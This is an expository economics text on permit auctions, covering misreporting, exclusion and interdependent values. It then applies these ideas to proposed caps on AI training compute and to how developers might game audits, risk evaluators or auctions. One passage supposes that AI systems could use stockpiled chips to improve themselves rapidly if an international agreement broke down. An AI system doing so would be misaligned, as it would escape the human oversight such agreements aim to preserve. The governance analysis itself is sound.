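The second motive can easily outweigh the reward for honesty in a truthful auction. Suppose A expects the regulator to abandon the auction next year and charge each firm the full value it reported for 3 permits. If A reports truthfully, it gains 6.75 this year and nothing next year. If it claims that its line starts at 10.875 instead of 12, it gains 6.33 this year, and next year it pays 28.125 for permits worth 31.5, a gain of 3.375. By lying, A gives up 0.42 this year and gains about eight times as much next year.

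Firms can fear any of this even if the regulator doesn't plan it. According to Ausubel and Milgrom, the public has sometimes been outraged to learn that buyers of government assets paid much less than their announced maximum, and this outrage can lead to cancelled or renegotiated sales. A concentrated market also offers little anonymity. Even if the regulator publishes only total demand, each firm in a three-firm market can subtract its own demand to learn the combined demand of the other two.

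Ausubel's ascending auction reveals less about bidders' values because it stops at the clearing price. The regulator learns how many permits A wants at prices up to 9, but never learns that the first one was worth 12 to A. Ausubel and Milgrom add that a firm short of money can cut its requests as the price rises, whereas under sealed bids a spending limit can leave it without a dominant strategy, even if it could have afforded the final bill. The ascending auction still uses a rising clock, which made collusion easiest in laboratory experiments. Ausubel and Milgrom also note that people routinely give their maximum bids to online auction sites, so the fear of disclosure is not always decisive. But those sites have very many bidders, while a permit regulator may face the same three firms every year.

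## When a permit's value depends on who else holds one

Every mechanism described so far assumes that a firm cares only about its own permits and knows what they are worth to it. Both assumptions can fail when firms sell the same product.

A firm may gain or lose from the permits other firms hold. Economists call this effect an allocative externality. A cement maker, for example, loses sales if a nearby rival gets enough permits to run a second kiln. One firm may also know something that would change how much another firm thinks permits are worth to its business. If only one cement maker has tested a new way of capturing carbon, its results would help all of them estimate how many permits they will need. Economists describe the firms' values for permits as interdependent in this case.

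Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, cite Europe's sales of third-generation mobile licences as an example of both kinds of externality. A licence's value to a company depended on which competitors also got one, and each company knew things about costs and future demand that mattered to the others.

### Buying permits to raise a rival's costs

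In Hahn's model, a large firm trades too little in order to move the permit price in its own favour. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) added a second motive. If the firm's competitors need permits to produce, a higher permit price raises their costs, so they produce less and the price of the product rises. The large firm therefore wants to sell fewer permits, or buy more, than in Hahn's model.

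A large seller has two reasons to hold on to permits, since doing so raises both the permit price and its rivals' costs, so the distortion grows. A large buyer wants permits to be cheap for itself and expensive for its rivals, and these aims partly cancel. Exclusion can therefore worsen or reduce Hahn's inefficiency, depending on who starts with the permits. Exclusion is profitable only if the rivals depend on the same permit market.

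Montero doubts that anyone could tell from trading data whether a large firm is withholding permits to keep its product's price up. In his example, a large firm and a group of small firms have the same costs and start with one permit each. If everyone takes prices as given, the product sells for 6, another permit is worth 2 to each side, and nobody trades. If the large firm uses its power in both the product and permit markets, it makes less of the product, and another permit is worth only 1.43 to it but 2.11 to the small firms. There is still no trade, because the small firms would use the large firm's permits to produce more, which would lower the price of everything it makes.

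### Outbidding a rival for permits that stay idle

A two-firm example shows what such a firm's bids measure. Suppose the regulator is selling 4 permits as one lot. Firm L is the only maker of a product and already holds 6 permits. Firm S needs the lot to start making the same product. Each unit requires one permit and has no other production cost. If the firms sell Q units in total, the price is 12 − Q million dollars per unit.

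On its own, L does best by making 6 units, so it has no use for more permits. If S gets the lot, each firm does best by making 4 units when the other makes 4. The table compares the two outcomes in millions of dollars, excluding the price of the lot.

| | L wins the lot | S wins the lot |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 6 | 8 |
| Price | 6 | 4 |
| L's profit | 36 | 16 |
| S's profit | 0 | 16 |
| Customers' gain | 18 | 32 |
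| Extra harm from emissions | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 60 |

S would pay up to 16 for the lot, and L would pay up to 20 to avoid losing that much profit. In a second-price auction, L wins, pays 16 and leaves the permits unused.

Society would be better off by 6 if S won, because the two extra units are worth 10 to the customers who buy them and do 4 of harm. L's bid of 20 reflects none of this. It consists of 12 for the sales L would lose and 8 for the lower price on the 4 units it would still sell. A firm's willingness to pay is then its private gain from keeping a rival out, so the highest bid no longer shows which use of the permits is best.

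L can outbid S because it would earn 36 alone, more than the 32 the two firms would earn together as competitors. If S's product were different enough for the two to earn more than 36 together, S would win.

Excluding a newcomer is harder when several firms would benefit. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) studies bidders who gain by staying away from an auction. Suppose two established firms both want to keep a newcomer out. If one stays away, the other has to outbid the newcomer by itself, and the absent firm benefits without paying. Selling two lots instead of one can make exclusion easier, because each established firm can then buy one.

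### Paying to make sure that nobody gets it

A seller can earn money from others' fear of who might get an item, without selling anything. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared they would spread. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and both countries rewarded it with aid, payments or cancelled debts.

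Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how a seller could earn the most in such a situation. In their model, several buyers want one item, and each loses an amount that depends on which rival gets it. A buyer can't avoid this loss by staying away from the sale. The seller therefore announces that if a buyer refuses to take part, the item will go to the rival that buyer fears most. Each buyer will then pay up to the difference between that worst case and the actual outcome, even if it wins nothing. If every possible sale would harm the other buyers more than it would benefit the winner, the seller does best to keep the item and charge each buyer the loss it would suffer if its most feared rival got it.

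In the two-firm example, the lot of permits is worth 16 to S, and L would lose 20 if S got it. This seller would keep the lot and charge L 20 for doing so, which is more than the 16 it would get at auction. That outcome is efficient for L and S, but the model leaves out customers, who would be worse off.

Jehiel and colleagues also considered two buyers who each privately know their own value for the item and the harm their ownership would do to the other. These amounts are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller earns the most by selling only to a buyer whose value is above 0.75, whereas without the harm the threshold would be 0.5. A buyer whose value is below 0.75 never wins but still pays 0.375, because taking part lowers its expected harm from 0.5 to 0.125.

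The seller can't take account of how much harm a particular buyer would do. That harm doesn't affect what any deal is worth to the buyer, so no deal attracts only the less harmful buyers. The seller has to rely on the average harm, and may sell to a buyer that values the item at 0.8 but would cause harm of 1.

### Reports on every possible division

Clarke payments can handle allocative externalities if each firm knows how every division of the permits would affect it. The earlier proof still holds because it defined a firm's benefit over whole divisions. But firms must now report a value for every division, not just for their own permits.

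An example with three firms, adapted from Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2005 survey, shows why longer reports are needed. One lot is worth 10 to whichever firm wins it, but A and B would each be hurt more if the other won than if C did.

| Winner | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| B | −6 | 10 | −4 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 10 | 6 |

In a second-price auction, A has no single truthful bid, because winning is worth 16 to it if B would otherwise win and 12 if C would. In one equilibrium, A and B both bid 16, and one of them wins and pays 16. In another, C bids 14, A and B bid 12, and C wins and pays 12.

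If the firms report their whole columns, the regulator gives the lot to C. Without C, A and B could together gain at most 4. With C, they together lose 4, so C pays the difference, 8. A and B pay nothing, because neither changes the outcome.

These reports quickly become unmanageable. A firm that cares only about its own holdings of up to 9 permits reports 9 numbers. If it also cares who holds the others, its report must cover all 220 ways to divide up to 9 permits among three firms, or about 47 trillion ways to divide up to 100 permits among ten. If the regulator always issues the whole cap and the firm doesn't care which rivals hold the rest, its gain depends only on its own holding, so 9 numbers are enough again. If it does care which rivals hold them, one figure per rival for the harm per permit may be a good enough approximation.

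Full reports from the firms don't protect customers, because customers don't bid. In the two-firm example, a regulator that counted only the firms' reports and the harm from emissions would find that giving S the lot loses 8 in total. It would withhold the lot and charge L 12, the gain that L's report had prevented. If the regulator also counted the customers' gain of 14, S would get the lot and pay 10.

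### When another firm knows part of the answer

When values are interdependent, a firm can sometimes lower the price it pays by underreporting what it knows. Suppose two firms bid for one lot after each has privately tested a new technology, with results a for firm A and b for firm B. The lot is worth a + b/2 to A and b + a/2 to B, so if a is 8 and b is 4, it is worth 10 to A and 8 to B. Suppose also that a regulator calculates both values from the firms' reports, gives the lot to the firm with the higher value, and charges it the other firm's value. If both report truthfully, A wins and pays 8. But A could report 5, still win, and pay only 6.5, because its report also affects the value the regulator calculates for B.

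The regulator can fix this by charging A the value calculated for it at the lowest report that would still have won. Here that report is 4, so A pays 6 for any report above 4. Truthful reporting is then A's best choice if B is truthful. But if B falsely claims a result of 7, a truthful A pays 10.5 for a lot worth 10. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains that truthful reporting therefore can't be a dominant strategy when values are interdependent. The most a regulator can hope for is an ex post equilibrium, in which honesty is best for each firm whatever the others know, as long as the others are honest too.

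This rule also requires each firm's information to affect its own value more than its rival's. It has bad equilibria as well. If A always claims 100 and B always claims 0, A wins and pays nothing, and B could win only by paying 150. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Chung and Ely, 2019) aims to address this weakness, which is common in such auctions.

### The impossibility result

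The rule works because each firm's private information is a single number. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that efficient and truthful rules almost never exist when firms have richer information that affects one another. The result assumes that:

- at least one firm's private information has two or more separate parts;
- this information affects other firms' gains;
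- what one firm knows is statistically independent of what the others know;
- each firm values every dollar equally.

The result holds even if honesty only has to be best on average, and even if the regulator can spend any amount on subsidies.

Suppose the regulator must choose between two divisions of the permits, X and Y, and only firm A knows what it would gain from each. A's gain under X costs nobody anything, but half of its gain under Y comes out of firm B's profits. In one case, A would gain 5 from X and 4 from Y, and in another, 9 from X and 8 from Y. A values X at 1 more than Y in both cases, so no price can lead it to choose X in one and Y in the other. But for A and B together, X is better by 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. If firm C would gain 4 more from Y than from X, the regulator should choose Y in the first case and X in the second.

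This conflict disappears only if each firm weighs the parts of its information against one another exactly as society does. Jehiel and Moldovanu's 1999 working paper of the same title shows that this happens when values are private or when each firm's information affects everyone equally, and otherwise only by coincidence. If each firm's information is a single number, the firm and society only need to rank the outcomes in the same order by how sensitive their value is to that number, a condition that is much easier to satisfy.

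Whether Clarke payments work for permits therefore depends on who knows about the harm. They work if L knows how much it would lose when S enters, because that loss is then part of L's own private value. But the impossibility result can apply if the loss depends on how efficient S's new plant is and only S knows that. Competing firms are likely to face a mixture of the two cases.

### Ways around it

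Later work both strengthened and limited this result. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) required honest reporting to be each firm's best choice, whatever the others know. They found that, under similar conditions, the only rules without lotteries that generally meet this standard choose the same outcome whatever the firms report.

Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, pointed out that this proof assumes at least two participants care which of any two outcomes occurs. The assumption fails if firms care only about their own permits, because then only A cares whether A or nobody gets a lot. Bikhchandani constructed a truthful auction for this case that uses the firms' reports, but the seller has to keep the lot when the two highest values are close. The exception therefore applies to firms that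 merely share information about costs, but not to rivals like L and S.

The regulator can also delay the payments. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) shows that an efficient rule exists if the regulator allocates the permits, lets firms see what they gained, and then sets the payments. Under a Groves-style rule, each firm's final payment depends on the gains the other firms report, so a firm loses nothing by reporting its own gain carelessly. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example with one buyer and one seller in which a rule of this kind is efficient but can't guarantee that both will want to take part.

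A regulator could also settle for less than full efficiency. For some kinds of valuations, *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (2023) gives a truthful rule for a single item that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best possible value. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) uses lotteries to get its positive results for several items. These guarantees are for the worst case, and a regulator with only a few large firms may not want to leave part of the decision to chance.

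Correlation between participants' private information could also help. Jehiel and Moldovanu call independence their most restrictive assumption and suspect that efficient rules may exist without it. But the known schemes that exploit correlation can require unlimitedly large payments.

### What a regulator can do about exclusion

The simplest remedy for exclusion is a use-it-or-lose-it rule. If L's idle permits passed to S in time for S to use them, L would gain nothing by buying them. But a regulator usually learns which permits were idle only after the year has ended. L could also evade the rule by running its dirtiest equipment to use up permits. And confiscating spare permits would remove much of a firm's reward for cutting its emissions further than planned.

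A regulator can set a holding limit without knowing why a firm wants permits. If nobody in the example could hold more than 6 permits, L could not buy them all. But like the 25% purchase limits, a holding limit can keep permits from a large firm that would use them well. It may also fail when there are several established firms. In Europe's mobile licence sales, a company could generally buy only one licence per country, but two established companies could still have bought one each to keep out a newcomer.

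If firms could bid on complete divisions of the permits, specifying what every firm gets, the regulator would learn how much each firm values excluding its rivals. This is feasible for three firms and a few lots. But the regulator would be asking firms to put a price on keeping rivals out, and it would choose the wrong division if it left customers out of the total value. The bids also can't reveal harm that only the firm causing it knows about.

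Instead, the regulator can publish its own value for each allocation of permits, much as it sets a value for the damage from emissions. Firms' incentives to report truthfully don't change as long as this value doesn't depend on their reports. In the two-firm example, S gets the lot whenever the regulator puts the customers' gain above 8, so the regulator can estimate well below the true 14 and still choose correctly. But it has to estimate the gain without the firms' help, and L has a reason to argue for a lower figure. If the regulator put the gain at zero, it would withhold the permits, and L would be 8 million dollars better off than if S got the lot, even after paying its charge of 12 million.

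Resale can undo the results of either kind of bidding. If S wins the permits for 10, L can offer S 18 for them, which is more than S would earn by using them and less than L would lose if S kept them. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest in their survey that a good initial allocation may not last without restrictions on resale. A holding limit that also covers later trades would block this sale while leaving the other firms free to trade, so a regulator that relies on its own weighting would still need such a limit.

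## Permits for training compute

AI developers would probably care about their rivals' permits, but none has ever had to bid for one. By early December 2026, no government had issued a tradable permit for compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says there are countless proposals for slowing AI, but nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like.

The closest thing to a compute permit now in force is an American export control. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad if they give Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. Officials judge applications case by case, with no stated factors, and expect about a hundred more a year. Developers cannot bid against each other for these licences,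 so the rule does not reveal what compute is worth to them.

### Three permit proposals

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Joel Christoph, February 2026) proposes a system modelled on emissions trading. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them in each period. Developers would obtain tradable permits, and auctions would raise revenue. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the cap.

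The regulator sets the total, the evaluators judge the risk, and the developers show how much they value compute by bidding and trading. Christoph expects trade to move scarce compute to its highest-valued uses. This works only if no participant can move the price, and he doesn't discuss developers large enough to move it.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would exempt training because they fear that capping it would damage research. Their permits cover inference, the running of finished models for customers. Each company's free allowances, measured in electrical power, would equal the number of operations it performs, times a benchmark for power per operation, times an assistance factor that is normally 1. The company could sell the allowances or save them for later years.

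In one model, a company chooses its number of operations, x, to maximize −x⁻ᵏ − ax, where the first term is the loss from a weaker model and a is the cost per operation. The best choice is (k/a) raised to the power 1/(k + 1). A permit price of b per operation raises the cost per operation to a + b, so the company performs fewer operations. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, for example, it performs 10 units of operations without permits and 5 when the permit price is 0.03.

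This result assumes that a company's free allocation is fixed, but under the formula the allocation grows with the company's operations. If a company uses exactly the benchmark amount of power per operation, it uses up one allowance for each further operation and gets one back when the regulator updates the allocation. The company then has a reason to use less power per operation but almost none to perform fewer operations, so the total number of allowances depends on how much the companies grow, even though the regulator sets the benchmark.

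Under Bornstein and Bedi's proposal, companies report their operations and power use, which an auditor can check, but not what permits are worth to them. The model takes the permit price as given, so no company can influence it. The only provision on market power would let the regulator lower the assistance factor for a company that engages in "monopolistic actions".

The most ambitious permit proposal appears in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In its Plan A, the group recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centres. The scenario also includes permits to build robots or compute, which are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded" (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*). The revenue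 would go to the public as a Citizen's Dividend.

Under Plan A, as described in the LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040*, production of robots and compute could grow no more than fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 would be 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, and a robot permit would cost about $200,000. Selling all 80 million robot permits would raise $16 trillion, or roughly $45,000 for each American, which is also the dividend the review gives for 2032. The reviewer expects a higher permit price under Plan A's own assumptions.

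Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast on the plan, describe a cap of one doubling a year. The figure may refer to the whole economy, which grows by about 85% a year in the scenario. By comparison, Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind leading models already doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year.

Under Plan A, governments negotiate the total, and companies' bids reveal how much they value permits. The negotiation may be the harder part. The LessWrong review finds no natural way to split the limits between the United States and China. Equal limits per person would shrink China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to limits based on the numbers in place at the time. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has almost no procedure for governments to permit or prohibit particular uses of compute.

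The permit text that Growiec and colleagues quote sets no limit on how much one company may buy. They treat the scheme as a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and note that ownership of the robots and chips would stay concentrated. They think selling permits before anyone builds the hardware would make the charge harder to evade than a tax.

### Limiting each company's own use

Larsen and Dean (2026), members of the same group, have since proposed a simpler rule for the United States in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The rule would cap the share of its compute that a company may use to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for such research and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

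An earlier proposal by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *How to pace the US frontier*, would instead set minimum shares for certain uses of compute. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work that it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would move compute and staff away from risky research only after AI's role in that research passed a set threshold.

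A company has nothing to trade under these rules, so it can't manipulate a permit price. But the regulator doesn't learn what compute is worth, and it doesn't control the total, because a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its research and stay within the 15% limit.

### How few bidders there would be

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI startups have raised at least $100 million each. But only five companies have been able to spend the billions that a leading model now costs, and three of those have had little success. ChinaTalk's article on remote access mentions six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. A worldwide auction of training permits might therefore attract nine or ten serious bidders, and an American one about five.

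The cost of chips explains why there are so few large participants. Bornstein and Bedi put the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ operations. By their figures, an H100 costs about $30,000 and can perform about 67 trillion operations per second at half its maximum rating. A run of that size would therefore need about 470,000 of these chips running for a year, and the chips would cost about $14 billion.

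Market power depends on how training compute is divided among the five companies, which none of these counts shows. Five equal companies would hold 20% each. If one held half, it would face the same choice as the dominant firm in the earlier thirty-firm example, which could raise its gain by up to a third by misreporting.

### Five developers and nine permits

In this illustrative example, five developers, A to E, have 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the demand for permits. Each permit covers a large, divisible block of training compute, and prices are in units of $100 million. Together the developers want 36 − 3p permits at price p, as in the earlier examples. The regulator has fixed the cap at 9 permits, so the efficient price is 9 units, or $900 million per permit.

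In a plain uniform-price auction, each developer bids for fewer permits than it wants. In the linear equilibrium, A asks for 52% of its true demand at each price and E asks for 92%. The permit price is 7.37.

| Developer | Efficient permits | Permits in the plain auction | Value of its last permit there | Clarke payment | Discount on a price of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 28.80 | 11.1% |
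| B | 2.25 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 19.13 | 5.6% |
| C | 1.8 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 15.53 | 4.2% |
| D | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 7.95 | 1.9% |
| E | 0.45 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 4.01 | 0.9% |

The plain auction moves 0.7 permits from A to its smaller rivals. This lowers the total value of the permits by only 0.5 out of 94.5, because the rivals value them nearly as much as A does. The public collects 66.4, compared with 75.4 under Clarke payments, which divide the permits correctly. Montero's auction reaches the same result as Clarke payments by collecting 81 and refunding 5.6.

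Honest bidding therefore raises revenue by 9 units, or 900 million dollars, but improves the use of compute very little. All five developers would prefer the plain auction. A gains 9.9 from it instead of 9.0, and E gains 1.6 instead of 0.7 because A has pushed down the price E pays.

A rule without bidding can do as well in this example. If the regulator lets every developer use 25% of the compute it would otherwise have used, each gets exactly its efficient number of permits, because the five developers differ only in size. This limit is close to what Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would mean for a company that now spends 64%.

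A uniform cut does worse if one developer has a better use for compute. Suppose the first permit is worth 16 to C and 12 to each of the others. A uniform cut to 25% then gives C 2.4 permits instead of the efficient 3.84, and total value is 2.2 below its maximum. A plain auction of the same 9.6 permits would lose only 0.5, and using Clarke payments would lose nothing. How much a permit market improves on a uniform cut therefore depends on how much the developers' values differ, which only the developers know.

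### Runs of a minimum size

The example lets developers use any fraction of a permit. ChinaTalk's article on a slowdown suggests that having less compute need not be disastrous for a developer. Each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used, so a developer that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less capability than one might expect. Even so, a training run below a certain scale might not produce a model that anyone would pay for.

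Suppose each of the five developers needs at least 2 permits to get any value from them. At a price just above 8.67, A, B and C want 8.5 permits between them. Just below that price, D also wants 2, and total demand jumps to 10.5. No price makes demand equal 9, so a uniform-price auction can't clear. The best allocation of the 9 permits gives 4.2 to A, 2.6 to B, 2.1 to C and none to D or E.

A developer can still do no better than report truthfully under Clarke payments, provided it can bid for whole packages. But permits are no longer substitutes for every developer, so payments can fall very low or developers can gain by bidding under false names, as happened when a large plant needed all the permits. The regulator would also decide who may train a leading model at all, a much larger decision than who trains slightly less.

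### Bidding to stay ahead

Part of a permit's value to a developer may come from the lead it protects. How much of a bid comes from wanting to keep permits away from rivals depends partly on a question raised in the LessWrong review: whether the winner of the race between developers takes everything, or the company in third place still makes its owners billionaires.

Suppose A loses 2 units for every permit that goes to a rival. Because all 9 permits will be issued, each one A buys saves it 2 units in addition to the value of using the compute, so its demand line starts at 14 instead of 12. If everyone bids honestly, the price rises from 9 to 9.8, and A gets 5.04 permits instead of 3.6. This raises its share of the cap from 40% to 56%, although it has no better use for the compute. Montero's refund and Clarke payments give the same division because they count A's loss as a real cost but leave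 out the benefit to customers from stronger competition.

A limit on how many permits one developer may hold would stop any one developer from buying most of them, but it would also turn away a large developer with good uses for more. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would reject any new regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. An auction without a holding limit could concentrate power in this way.

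### Bidders short of cash

Developers also differ in how much they can pay before a model earns anything. D's Clarke payment in the example is 7.95, or $795 million. If D could raise only $500 million, it would have to understate its demand and get about 0.57 permits instead of 0.9. Another permit would then be worth 10.1 to D, but only about 8.9 to the others.

Montero's auction is slightly harder on a bidder short of cash if the regulator collects the full price first and sends the refund later. For A, the difference is 360 million dollars. The regulator could subtract the refund from the bill, or accept payment in instalments and bear the loss if a developer failed. Free allowances like Bornstein and Bedi's avoid the problem, but the regulator gives up the revenue, and a developer short of cash might still sell its allowances to a richer rival.

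### How much harm another unit does

Regulators have a physical basis for estimating the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but much less basis for estimating the damage from a unit of compute. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk even under existing law. Christoph wants to cap training compute but warns that compute "is not harm".

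The LessWrong review of Plan A discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's concern about letting the number of chips grow under an agreement. He calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because AI systems could use them to improve themselves much faster if the agreement broke down. On this view, the harm from another permit depends on whether later governments keep the agreement. The reviewer replies that the risk depends more on how much people have learned about making AI systems safe by the time an agreement breaks down, and concludes that the danger of compute growth is very uncertain.

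Too little compute could also do harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan's designers don't want to go as slowly as possible because they expect agreements to decay over a few decades and think inspectors could find only about 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% might need somewhat more than a decade to build a dangerous system with them. At a very low cap, another permit might therefore reduce total harm, so marginal damage would start negative and then rise.

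Montero's auction treats marginal damage as a supply curve, which could cross the demand curve more than once if marginal damage falls and then rises. The firm-by-firm taxes that Dasgupta and colleagues designed don't require marginal damage to rise, but the regulator must know the damage curve.

A would have a financial reason to argue that the marginal damage curve is steep, even if everyone agreed that 9 permits at a price of 9 is the efficient outcome. In Montero's auction, A's refund is zero if each permit does 9 of harm, 2.3 if marginal damage rises in a straight line from zero, and 3.6 if the regulator fixes the cap, as though a tenth permit would be catastrophic. A would get the same 3.6 permits in all three cases, but its bill could differ by as much as 360 million dollars.

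### Harm that depends on the developer

The same amount of compute may also be more dangerous when some developers use it than when others do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

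Christoph's risk multiplier deals with this. If a unit of compute from B does 1.5 times as much harm as one from A, then requiring B to hold 1.5 permits for it means both developers pay the correct amount at a single permit price. The true ratio is hard to find out. Much of the evidence on how safely a developer works is inside the company, and the developer's willingness to pay for permits doesn't reveal it because it concerns harm to others.

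A developer would gain far more by influencing the evaluators than by shading its bids. Suppose the evaluators halve C's multiplier and leave the others' at 1, so that C needs half a permit for each block of compute. If all bid honestly, the price rises to 9.18, C trains with 4.45 blocks instead of 1.8, and its gain increases from 2.7 to 16.5. If C's safeguards are no better than anyone else's, the total harm equals that of 11.2 blocks, a quarter more than the cap allows. Neither Clarke payments nor Montero's refund would prevent this, because the false information isn't in a bid.

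### Counting compute

A cap on compute also requires a way to measure it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists quantifiability as one property that makes compute a practical target, since inspectors can examine operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. Christoph notes that cloud providers already track usage by the hour for each chip.

Counting the chips a company runs is easier than establishing what it uses them for. Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job, convert the hours of different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. On the proposal's site, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the result about every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked it. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. Their basic method,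 they say, isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures.

An error of that size could let a participant gain more than dishonest bidding would. If A could hide 6% of its training compute from the auditors, it would need 0.22 fewer permits and save at least 1.9 units at a price of 9. Misreporting its demand in a plain auction would gain it at most 1.0 if the others bid honestly. A perfectly truthful auction would therefore be of limited use to a regulator that couldn't measure compute more accurately than this.

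Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns against restricting only large training runs. Developers would keep using other compute to find better methods, building up a "software overhang" that would produce a burst of progress once somebody approved the next large run. A permit for training alone would therefore reduce the harm by less than the fall in training compute suggests. Lifland also argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs verified disclosure of all compute, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

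Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A's designers would consider cap-and-trade for consumer chips if production of those chips were on course to roughly double. That would add many participants to the market, but the largest developers would be just as able to move the price.

### Compute prices as a check on bids

A regulator who distrusts the bids could look at what developers already pay for compute, but that price is not the value of a permit. A developer that rents chips keeps adding more until another hour of compute is worth no more to it than the rent. So without a cap, another permit would be worth nothing to it, however high the rent.

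Under a cap, a permit's value is the compute's value to the developer minus the rent. If a block of compute is worth 12 to the developer and rents for 3, the permit is worth 9. If the cap leaves many chips idle and the rent falls to 1, the permit is worth 11, although the developer's use for the compute hasn't changed. Part of the money from a permit auction would thus come out of chip owners' earnings.

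Changes in supply are a better guide to permit prices than the level of rents. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign data centres provide about a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, equal to some 1.2 million H100s. If the American licensing rule cuts off much of that, Chinese rents should rise above rents elsewhere. The gap would roughly equal the value to a Chinese laboratory of the right to use another chip, which is the closest an existing market comes to a permit price.

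The American government's *2025 AI Action Plan* supports a financial market for compute, modeled on the spot and forward markets for commodities. A forward or futures contract fixes a price today for compute at a later date, so a regulator could use that price to estimate the rents traders expect before setting the next cap. The price would not measure how much the largest developers would pay for more compute, particularly if they own their chips and rarely rent. These developers might also be big enough to influence the price, and using it to set a minimum bid would give them a reason to push it down.

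### Agreements between developers

Developers could limit training compute by agreement, without any regulator. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly backed him.

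On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety.

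An agreement between competitors to cut output can benefit or hurt society, depending on how much harm the output does. In the earlier two-firm example, a single maker sold 6 units, while two competing makers would have sold 8. Suppose the two had agreed to sell 6 between them and defended this as a way to reduce emissions. Harm would fall by 4 and their joint profit would rise by 4, but their customers would lose 14. If the extra 2 units caused harm of 20 instead of 4, the same agreement would benefit society. A court that looked only at the lower output couldn't tell whether the firms had acted to protect the public or to raise the price.

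If a government sets the cap, developers do not need to agree on a total, but they could still collude in the auction by bidding through one developer or settling their shares in advance. Montero's warning that collusion over permits can spread to other markets is especially relevant here, because the developers also compete to sell AI services.

Frequent, verified public figures on each developer's research compute would let the public check that everyone is keeping to the cap, but they would also let the members of a cartel check on one another. If the regulator published only the total, each of the five developers could subtract its own use to find what the other four were using together, but could not tell which of them had broken a private agreement.
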